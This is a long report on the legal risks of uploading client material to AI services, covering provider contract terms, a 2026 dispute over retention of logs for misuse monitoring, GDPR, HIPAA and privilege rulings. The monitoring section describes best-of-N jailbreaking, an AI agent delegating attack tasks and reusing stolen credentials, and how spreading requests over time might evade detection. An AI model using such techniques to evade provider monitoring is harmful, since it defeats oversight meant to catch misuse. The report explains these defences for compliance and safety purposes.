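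The cloud-supplier argument also concerns only what a client has implicitly allowed, so it can't override an explicit limit. Leben treats clients' guidelines and court orders as separate constraints for this reason. The argument won't help the consultant whose clause names the permitted recipients, or a tax preparer who needs a signed consent. Even a permitted upload may not preserve legal privilege or trade-secret protection, which have their own tests.

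Leben's practical objection to asking clients for consent every time is that they can be hard to reach in urgent or low-value cases, which is when AI would save the most work. Advisers can avoid much of this difficulty by asking at the start of the engagement. The request would have to name the tool and the kinds of material involved, since the ABA's committee does not accept a general authorisation as informed consent.

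## What the provider's contract promises about training, storage and review

An adviser who asks a client for consent has to explain what the AI provider will do with the material, and her best evidence is the provider's contract with her firm. This contract usually consists of several documents, and a promise in one can have an exception in another. Anthropic's main business terms, for example, incorporate a usage policy, a data processing agreement (the contract that privacy law requires for personal data) and separate terms for particular products. Much of the detail about storage is in help articles.

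The table shows the defaults for ordinary accounts. Most of Google's and Microsoft's terms date from 2025, so a customer should check that they are still current before relying on them.

| Account | May the provider train on the material? | How long does it store it? | May its staff read it? | Terms from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, for abuse checks, support, legal matters and, without an opt-out, model improvement | 2026 |
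| OpenAI, business plans | Only if the customer opts in | API safety logs: up to 30 days. ChatGPT Enterprise: the customer decides | Yes, for abuse checks on stored logs | 2026 |
| Anthropic, personal Claude | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Training copies: up to five years | Yes, mainly when automated checks flag a chat | 2026 |
| Anthropic, business plans | Only if the customer joins a data-sharing programme | API: up to 30 days, longer if flagged | Yes, mainly when automated checks flag a conversation | 2026 |
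| Google, personal Gemini | Yes, while the activity setting is on | 18 months by default. Chats that reviewers have seen: up to three years | Yes, a sample | 2025 |
| Google, Gemini in Workspace | Only with the customer's permission | The customer's administrator decides | Only with the customer's permission | 2025 |
| Microsoft, personal Copilot | Yes in most countries, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | Yes, some conversations | 2025 |
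| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | In the customer's own Exchange system, until its policy deletes it | Not for abuse checks | 2025–2026 |

### Training

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its business plans, prohibit the company from training models on what customers send or on the answers. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and it applies the same default to its business versions of ChatGPT.

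Anthropic also has an opt-in, so the two promises are more alike than they look. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that turns on Development Partner Mode allows Anthropic to use the data the customer submits, including to train models. These product terms override the main terms where the two conflict. A consultant who has read only the main terms wouldn't know whether her firm's administrator had turned the setting on.

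Customers can also pay for fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on their own files. Anthropic's terms permit this if the training is solely for that customer's use. For a consultancy, the customer is the whole firm, so fine-tuning on one client's cost reports doesn't breach the terms. It still carries the same risk of exposing one client's information to another as the self-learning tools that worried the ABA's committee.

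Feedback buttons are easy to overlook. Anthropic may use any feedback a business customer gives about the service, and its main terms leave open whether a rated conversation counts as part of the feedback. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI has treated a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. An employer can avoid the problem by switching off the buttons where the product allows it, or by telling staff not to rate answers about client work.

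Using an API doesn't guarantee business terms. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API treated paid and unpaid use differently. In most countries, Google could use prompts from unpaid use to improve its products, human reviewers could read them, and Google told developers not to send anything confidential. A developer who tests a tool on real client files with a free key may therefore be giving those files less protection than the finished product will.

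### Storage, and what zero data retention leaves out

When a report arrives through the API, OpenAI puts one copy in its safety log and may keep another with the feature that processed the request. The Responses API, for instance, keeps response data for at least 30 days by default. Customers that OpenAI approves can choose between two controls. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of the safety log but doesn't change what the features store. Zero data retention keeps content out of the log and also stops the main interfaces from storing responses.

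Even under zero data retention, OpenAI's file store, batch jobs, saved conversations and searchable file collections can still keep material. OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If its software flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, because US law requires the company to report such material.

An enterprise subscription doesn't by itself provide zero data retention. For Claude Code, Anthropic offers it only to qualified accounts, and an administrator can't turn it on without Anthropic's approval. Even with zero data retention, Anthropic may store content where the law requires it or to combat misuse. Zero data retention also may not cover what Anthropic passes to outside websites during a web search, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for third-party features that a customer chooses to use.

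The consultant whose client requires storage within the European Economic Area (EEA) could separately ask OpenAI for European data residency, which also keeps the model's processing in Europe for supported features. OpenAI's European region includes Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, so she would need to ask whether her client accepts that. In several other regions, including the UK, Canada and Japan, OpenAI promises only local storage and may process the text elsewhere. Account and usage data that contain no customer content can leave the chosen region regardless.

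OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own systems, without human review unless the law requires it. It may instead keep content that its software flags and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. An adviser who had told a client that the provider stores nothing would have to correct this as soon as such a notice arrived.

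### Confidentiality and liability

Providers normally promise confidentiality in their business terms, which matters when a client's agreement allows disclosure only to suppliers with comparable duties. Anthropic treats everything a business customer submits as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use this material only to perform the contract and exercise its rights under it, and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need it and have equivalent duties. It must also protect the material with at least reasonable care. OpenAI likewise includes customer content in its definition of confidential information, but its 2024 terms for individuals outside Europe contained no duty of confidentiality.

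If a court or the law requires Anthropic to disclose a customer's material, Anthropic must promptly tell the customer, unless the law forbids this, and cooperate with efforts to narrow the disclosure. A court can also order a provider to keep records that it would otherwise delete. Anthropic must promptly destroy confidential information on request, except copies in automated backups and anything the law requires it to keep. The terms set no deadline for deleting the backups, so they may not satisfy a client agreement that requires all copies to be destroyed within ten days.

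A customer can usually recover little money after a breach. Anthropic's terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, lost business and damage to reputation, as far as the law allows. These limits have no exception for breaches of confidentiality. If a consultancy had paid $20,000 in that period and Anthropic carelessly exposed the manufacturer's cost report, the consultancy could recover at most $20,000 under these terms, however much the manufacturer claimed from it. The consultancy could still ask a court to order Anthropic to stop using or disclosing the report. OpenAI's cap is also tied to 12 months' spending, according to ConductAtlas's summary of its business terms.

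For beta products, Anthropic's liability cap falls to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. A firm that tries a new feature on its most sensitive files may therefore have the least protection when using the least mature software.

The customer's own obligations can be larger. By accepting Anthropic's terms, a consultancy promises that it has all the rights and permissions needed to submit its material. So a consultant who uploads a report in breach of an agreement with her client probably also puts her firm in breach of Anthropic's terms. If the client sued Anthropic over the upload, the consultancy would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, except to the extent that Anthropic's own breach or unlawful conduct caused the claim. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to this obligation.

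Large customers such as banks can negotiate better terms, but a ten-person consultancy will usually have to accept the standard ones.

### Changes to the terms

Anthropic can change its standard business terms by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if a change in the law requires it. Changes don't apply retroactively, and a customer that objects can end the contract at any time. But a client engagement may last a year or more, so the terms the client consented to may change before the work ends.

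A provider can also attach new conditions to a new model without changing the existing contract. Anthropic did this in June 2026, and the dispute that followed changed what zero data retention means at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The 2026 dispute over storage

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By November, the rule also applied to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Any commercial customer can use Fable, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

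The rule applied even when customers reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells customers with zero data retention to turn storage on for a workspace before using the new models there. Their other workspaces keep zero data retention. Anthropic therefore didn't start storing prompts that customers had sent under the old arrangement, but customers who wanted its best models had to give up the arrangement for that work. This differs from some reports, such as Mentat's unsigned article *Zero, with an asterisk*, which described Anthropic as keeping prompts even for customers with zero-retention contracts.

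#### The safety argument

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. The attack is obvious from the whole series, even though each attempt may look unimportant. Similarly, requests from someone using a stolen password can look ordinary until someone compares them with the account's usual traffic.

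OpenAI agreed about the problem. At a briefing for reporters, its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access and security tools in another. Either conversation could be normal research, but together they might suggest preparations for an attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a real example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

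A system that checks each request and then discards it would have trouble finding such patterns, which is a strong argument for some storage. The argument for keeping data for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but did not explain why that period should be 30 days. The need for storage also doesn't establish that the provider has to hold the data.

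By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. But a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after automated checks flag it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

#### The customers' objections

These limits didn't solve the customers' problem, which was mostly their commitments to others. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies generally saw the value of monitoring. But an AI provider that stores data becomes one more trusted supplier, so the companies would have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive data.

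Many also objected to outside reviewers. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information and drug safety reports. Their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance, but a reviewer at Anthropic doesn't, however carefully the company selects her.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the EU's GDPR. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR doesn't forbid suppliers from storing data. Contracts and industry rules were probably at least as large an obstacle. Mentat's article says that Microsoft told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work the day after its launch. This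 would be notable because Microsoft resells the model, but the article is anonymous and therefore weak evidence.

According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. About a week later, its main competitor announced that it would not adopt one.

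#### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated software examines related conversations together. When the software finds a likely risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't open even flagged conversations unless the customer chooses to share them for an appeal.

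OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data company. It also reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Personal ChatGPT accounts aren't eligible.

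#### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is similar to OpenAI's design and was developed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys and access rules, while Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Customers choose separately whether to store the conversations themselves, hold the keys and exclude human review by Anthropic, so a firm that signs up doesn't automatically get all three.

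When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers and that the customer's security team can retrieve. The team then looks up the conversations in its own storage and, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), reports its findings to Anthropic. The main difference from OpenAI's system therefore seems to be what the provider learns directly. OpenAI receives a category and a severity from its software, while Anthropic relies at least partly on the customer's own account.

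This reliance could be a weakness because, although a bank would want to investigate a stolen password, a customer misusing the model would be reviewing its own alerts. Eligibility checks reduce this risk, and Anthropic's real-time filters still examine every request. Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic hasn't published the length of the monitoring window, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could avoid detection by spreading requests over several weeks.

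#### What was available by December

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It worked with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon or Google, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. When Amazon or Google runs the model, that company also runs the monitoring, and the conversations stay in its environment. Customers pay only for their cloud storage. Because the system is a beta, it may fall under Anthropic's $1,000 liability cap, and a firm should clarify whether it does before using it for client material.

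Eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary zero data retention for a limited time, while the 30-day storage rule still applies to everyone else using these models. Anthropic restricts the offer to customers' "own internal business applications" and may change or withdraw it. A consultancy would need to ask whether work for its clients counts as internal. The offer suggests that Anthropic considers the loss of stored logs an acceptable risk for selected customers, at least for a few months.

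By late 2026, OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option for customers who set up their own storage. It also referred to a technical white paper on the system, which OpenAI had promised for September.

Under both systems, the provider can truthfully say that it doesn't retain the conversations, but the customer still retains them. If the consultancy uses either system, the manufacturer's cost report will sit in a log in the consultancy's own cloud account. The consultancy can decide who opens this log, which is better than the provider holding a copy. It must also delete the report when the client's agreement requires it, and keep staff who work for the manufacturer's competitors out of the log.

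### What audits verify

Customers can't inspect a provider's computers, so they often rely on SOC 2 reports. For each report, an independent accounting firm uses criteria published by the AICPA to examine the provider's controls for security, and sometimes for confidentiality, privacy and other matters. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

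OpenAI has completed a SOC 2 audit covering security and confidentiality. Such an audit can give good evidence that the company limits staff access, encrypts stored data and has a working process for deleting it. But the auditors test samples rather than follow each customer's files, so their report won't show that OpenAI deleted a specific cost report on the thirtieth day or kept all of a customer's prompts out of training. A customer should also check which products the report covers, because it may not include features launched after the audit period.

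Some of the newer controls let customers check more for themselves. Anthropic offers eligible organisations logs of access to their retained data. If the files are in the customer's own cloud storage, its records can show who opened them, and if the customer holds the encryption keys, it can withdraw them to make the stored copies unreadable. But the text has to be readable on the provider's or cloud company's machines while the model processes it, and the customer's logs don't show what happens to it there.

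Customers therefore still rely largely on the provider's word that it keeps no other copy, that its monitoring software passes on only the promised signal, and that it doesn't train on the material. The Next Web made this point about Private Safety Processing in August, when outsiders had no technical details at all. A white paper lets experts look for flaws in the design, but only an inspection of the running system could establish that OpenAI built it as described. The promises carry some weight even without an inspection, because a provider that broke them would be in breach of contract and could lose many of its largest customers. That potential loss is a stronger deterrent than liability capped at 12 months' fees.

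## What privacy law requires when the material names people

The people named in a document usually have no agreement with the firm that uploads it or with the AI provider. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, still gives them rights in Europe, which the firm must respect even if its client permits the upload and the provider's terms are good. The United States has no comparable general federal law, only rules for particular sectors and states.

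Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example, a company in the EU, decides to close a plant and hires the same consultancy to help plan the redundancies. The manufacturer sends a list of 600 employees with names, jobs, sites, ages, salaries, start dates and days of sick leave. The consultant wants to upload the list to Claude through her firm's business plan and ask how much different ways of choosing whom to lay off would cost.

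### The staff list under a business plan

Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or by combining it with other information. The whole staff list qualifies. The earlier cost report might too, if it gives electricians' wages at a plant that employs only one electrician. The sick-leave column is health data, one of the GDPR's "special categories", which have stricter rules and also include trade union membership and religion.

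The GDPR gives most of the duties to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The manufacturer is the controller of its staff data, and an AI provider under a business plan is normally a processor. The consultancy could be either. If it applies the manufacturer's selection rules, it is probably a processor. If it decides which data it needs and how to analyse them, as auditors and law firms often do, it is more likely to be a controller too. An engagement letter can name the role, but regulators look at who makes these decisions.

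A controller needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. Consent is a poor choice here because few employees can freely refuse their employer. The manufacturer would more likely rely on legitimate interests, which means it must have a genuine interest, need the processing to pursue it, and check that the employees' interests don't outweigh it. Planning a closure is a genuine interest, but the manufacturer would struggle to show that it must send names to the model to calculate redundancy pay. Processing health data also requires a specific exception, such as the one for duties under employment law, and preparing a cost estimate probably doesn't qualify.

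The manufacturer's lawful basis also covers processors that only follow its instructions, so the AI provider doesn't need its own. But if the manufacturer has no lawful basis for the analysis, a contract with a provider can't create one.

The manufacturer collected most of this information to employ and pay people. It may reuse the information only for a compatible purpose, and may share no more than that purpose requires. Workforce planning is probably compatible. The manufacturer also has to tell employees who receives their data, or at least what categories of recipient do, so a privacy notice that mentions only payroll suppliers would need updating.

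Asking the model to rank people for dismissal would be much riskier than asking it for costs. The GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Having a manager sign the model's list without examining it may therefore not help much.

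### What a data processing agreement contains

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data, and to have a contract with each. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) is a typical example of such a contract, and it overrides Anthropic's main business terms where the two conflict.

| Subject | What Anthropic promises | What the customer still has to do |
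|---|---|---|
| Use of the data | To process it only to provide or maintain the service, on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise | Make sure the instructions are lawful |
| New subprocessors | Notice in advance, with 15 days to object | Read the notices, because silence counts as consent |
| Requests from individuals | To forward them promptly and help with them | Answer them, normally within a month |
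| Security breaches | Written notice within 48 hours of becoming aware | Decide whether to tell the regulator and the people affected |
| Audits | Copies of audit reports, and normally one customer audit a year at most | Ask, and usually pay |
| End of the contract | Deletion within 30 days, except for legal duties, disputes and combating harmful use | Ask for a copy within that period |

Anthropic's addendum leaves customers to determine the ordinary categories of personal data but lists the special categories as "None". Article 28 requires the contract to specify the types of data, so a consultancy that uploads the staff list with its sick-leave column would be sending health data under a contract that lists none. It should remove the column or negotiate different wording.

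Signing the addendum lets Anthropic process data for the consultancy, but it doesn't establish that the consultancy may use the data this way. It also doesn't give the manufacturer's permission, because the manufacturer isn't a party to the addendum.

### When the consultancy is only a processor

If the consultancy is the manufacturer's processor, Anthropic becomes a subprocessor, and the manufacturer has to authorise this in writing before the upload. It can approve Anthropic specifically or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the consultancy must still tell the manufacturer about each new subprocessor and give it a chance to object. An old clause allowing "subcontractors" is therefore not enough if the consultancy doesn't tell the manufacturer that it has added an AI provider.

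The consultancy must also impose its own data protection duties on Anthropic, and it remains fully liable to the manufacturer if Anthropic fails to meet them. Anthropic's standard terms cap what the consultancy can recover, so it could have to bear most of a large loss itself. The addendum describes the customer as the controller, which would be wrong here, but it does include EU transfer clauses for data passing from one processor to another.

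In October 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, issued *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) at the Danish regulator's request. The opinion explains how far down the chain of processors a controller's duties reach. According to HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, controllers must always have the name, address and contact person of every processor and subprocessor readily available. For Copilot, that could include the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI themselves use. IAPP's *Controllers processors and subprocessors in chains* explains that the duty applies even to low-risk processing, though the controller can then check less thoroughly.

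Mondaq's *Latest EDPB opinion* summarises the position as giving the controller the final decision on each subprocessor. This is hard to reconcile with a standard AI contract. If the manufacturer objects to one of Anthropic's new suppliers, Anthropic promises only to work in good faith towards a solution, so the manufacturer can decide only whether the consultancy may keep using Claude for its data. The deadlines may also differ. The manufacturer's contract might give it 30 days to object, but Anthropic will treat the consultancy as having consented after 15.

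### Impact assessments, transfers and breaches

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. EU regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. Processing the staff list involves at least two, since employees are in a weak position to object and an AI service may count as new technology. Ranking individuals would add a third. The manufacturer must carry out the assessment, with help from the consultancy and the AI provider, which are both required to give it.

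The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, including letting staff elsewhere access data stored within the area. A firm can send data to an American company certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. Otherwise, firms usually rely on standard contractual clauses written by the Commission. Anthropic's addendum includes these automatically where the law requires them, but whoever sends the data still has to assess whether the destination country's law would undermine them.

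A controller must notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay. If Anthropic took its full 48 hours to give notice, the manufacturer would normally still have 72 hours, because regulators generally start counting when the processor informs the controller. But Anthropic's notice goes to the consultancy first, and the consultancy has to pass it on promptly, even over a weekend.

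### The same list through an employee's personal account

Suppose a colleague uploads the list through his personal account. The provider's contract is with him, so the consultancy has no data processing agreement with the provider. If the account allows training, the provider also uses the list for its own purposes, which makes it a controller for that use and not just a processor.

The manufacturer's interest in planning a closure doesn't provide a lawful basis for improving an AI provider's chatbot, and employees could hardly expect their salary records to be used for that. If the consultancy was a processor, it has also gone beyond its instructions. Under Article 28, a processor that decides the purposes and means itself counts as a controller for that processing, so the consultancy would need its own lawful basis and probably wouldn't have one. Switching off training removes the most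 serious part of the purpose problem, but the contract is still missing.

The consultancy has no transfer clauses with the provider for this upload. European users often contract with a provider's Irish subsidiary, which may then be responsible for sending the data on to the United States. Neither the consultancy nor the manufacturer has any say in how it does so. Nobody has assessed the risk or told the employees.

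The upload itself is probably a personal data breach, because the term covers unauthorised disclosure as well as hacking. Anthropic's 48-hour promise wouldn't help even if the colleague had used Claude, because it applies only to business customers and only when Anthropic's own security fails, which didn't happen here. The consultancy has to discover the upload and tell the manufacturer, which must then decide whether to notify the regulator, as Eindhoven did. If the manufacturer concludes that the risk is high, it must also tell the employees, and some of the 600 could learn about the planned redundancies from the breach notice.

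### Replacing the names with codes

The consultant could replace each name with a code and keep the key on her firm's computers. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation. Regulators long tended to treat pseudonymised data as personal data no matter who held it, as long as somebody had the key. The EU Court of Justice rejected that position in September 2025, in a case that also involved a consultancy.

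After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It pseudonymised some of the comments and sent them to Deloitte. Several people complained that the agency had never told them their data would go to Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed with them. The General Court annulled his decision, partly because he hadn't considered whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

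The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set that ruling aside. The Court accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. But it assessed the duty to inform people from the controller's position when the controller collected the data. The agency knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the General Court.

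The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation the same way. The coded staff list therefore remains personal data for the manufacturer, and for the consultancy while it holds the key. The manufacturer still needs a lawful basis and must tell its employees about the recipients.

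Whether the coded list is personal data for the AI provider depends on what else the provider can see. If the list includes only one 61-year-old maintenance manager at a small plant, and that person's name is on a public networking site, the provider may be able to identify them. The provider may also hold both versions of the list if the consultant uploaded the uncoded one to the same account earlier. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the codes instead of a data processing agreement. The codes are still worth using because they reduce the harm if the file leaks and help the manufacturer show that it shared only what the task required.

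### Regulators' guidance on generative AI

European regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, the developer has to show that the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The Board also expects organisations that use another company's model to make an appropriate check on whether its developer trained it lawfully. A small consultancy can't investigate a provider's training data, so this probably means reading the provider's documentation, looking for findings by regulators and recording what it checked.

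In 2024, Germany's data protection authorities advised employers to provide work accounts so that staff don't use private ones, to prefer closed systems, and to keep prompts out of AI training. They also warned that removing a name may not be enough if the context still identifies the person. Denmark's regulator expects technical measures where written instructions don't work, as the Kerteminde case showed.

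### What the 2026 reform would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. Part of it would have written a broad reading of the Deloitte ruling into the GDPR. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, information would have fallen outside the GDPR for an organisation if identifying the person was illegal or took disproportionate effort. That would have made it easier to argue that a coded staff list isn't personal data for an AI provider.

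The GDPR amendments in the Omnibus were not yet law by December 2026. News reports that the Omnibus has passed can be misleading, because the Commission split it into two proposals, one on AI and one on data. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the AI Act amendments reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, while the GDPR amendments remained with the member states.

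On 21 October, the EU member states agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) included a provision on passing pseudonymised data to a third party that could identify the people in it. A provider that already holds the uncoded list is such a third party.

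Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states also want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right for people to object. This could help a provider defend training on its users' chats, but it wouldn't allow a consultancy to send the provider its client's staff list. Under their position, each country would also have a national entry point for reporting breaches, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Rudl reports that the European Parliament expected to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that, so a firm planning an upload now should follow the existing GDPR.

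### The United States

An American company's staff list has much less protection. California's privacy act covers employees as well as consumers, but most of the other comprehensive state laws exempt employment data. The California act applies to businesses above certain size or data thresholds and requires a contract that limits what a supplier may do with the data. Anthropic makes matching promises in its addendum not to sell the data or use it outside the business relationship. Every state also has a breach notification law, but these typically cover only specified types of data, such as Social Security numbers.

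The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires non-bank lenders, tax preparers and similar financial firms to choose suppliers that can protect customer information, to bind them by contract to do so and to reassess them periodically. Bank regulators impose comparable rules on banks.

The rules for health data most resemble the European scheme. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers, and to suppliers that handle patient information for them, which it calls business associates. If a hospital asks the consultancy to find out why patients miss appointments and sends it the patients' records, the hospital doesn't need each patient's consent, because HIPAA allows it to use the records for running its business. But it must share no more than the work requires, and it needs a business associate agreement with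 the consultancy.

This contract must state how the consultancy may use the records. It must also require the consultancy to safeguard them, report breaches and, where feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends. The consultancy must put equivalent restrictions on its subcontractors. If it uses a hosted AI service to analyse the records, the AI provider also becomes a business associate, and the two need their own agreement before the first upload. This applies even if the provider promises that nobody will read the records. In 2016 guidance on cloud computing, the US health department treated a company that stores only encrypted patient data, without the key, as a business associate.

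A signed agreement may not cover every product. Under separate Anthropic rules, customers with such an agreement can use the company's most capable models for patient data only in certain configurations. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but a hospital still needs to check that its agreement covers the features its staff use.

If an employee of the consultancy uploads the records through a personal account, there is no agreement with the provider, and the law presumes a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The consultancy must tell the hospital no later than 60 days after discovering the breach, and the hospital must tell the patients. A breach affecting 500 or more people also requires prompt notice to the health department, and usually to the local media if more than 500 of them live in one state.

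HIPAA excludes employment records that a hospital holds as an employer, such as its staff list, even when they include sick leave. The consultancy would therefore need a health-data contract to analyse patients' missed appointments, but not to plan redundancies among the nurses.

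## Privilege, trade secrets and court orders for chat records

Even when the client has approved an upload and privacy law allows it, the upload can hurt the client in a later dispute. A prosecutor or an opponent in a lawsuit may demand the file, the prompts and the model's answers. Privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer, may not cover them. A company that sues someone for taking its trade secrets must also show that it took reasonable steps to protect them, which is harder after a careless upload.

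### What privilege and work-product protection cover

In US federal courts, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A client who voluntarily shows one to an outsider normally waives, or loses, the privilege. Courts make an exception for some outsiders who help the lawyer give advice. The exception goes back to United States v. Kovel, a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a law firm.

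Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents prepared by or for a party, as well as those prepared by its lawyer. An opponent with a substantial need for the facts in these documents can sometimes get those facts, but the lawyer's opinions have stronger protection. Work-product protection is also harder to waive than attorney-client privilege, because showing a document to an outsider normally waives the protection only if the outsider is the opponent or is likely to pass the document on to them.

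Most of what a consultancy produces has neither protection. The manufacturer's cost report is business advice and isn't privileged, so uploading it can't waive privilege. Uploading could waive a protection if the manufacturer's lawyers hired the consultancy to help them fight a claim by dismissed employees, or if the manufacturer's files include a memo from its lawyers about the plant closures, which a consultant could easily upload along with everything else.

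### United States v. Heppner

In November 2025, FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. They searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. Heppner had created these documents after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. The documents set out a defence strategy and arguments he might make about the facts and the law. Some of the information he typed in came from his lawyers, and he later gave them the results, but they had not told him to use Claude.

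In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled that prosecutors could read the documents. He announced the ruling on 10 February and gave his reasons a week later. In Rakoff's view, the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough on its own to defeat the claim of privilege.

Rakoff also found that the conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.

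Rakoff thought the purpose of the conversations was a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude to talk to them. But he had used it on his own initiative, so the question for Rakoff was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged.

Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed in was privileged, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. That reasoning could affect many more people, because under it a client who pastes her lawyer's letter into a personal chatbot to ask what it means could lose the privilege in the letter.

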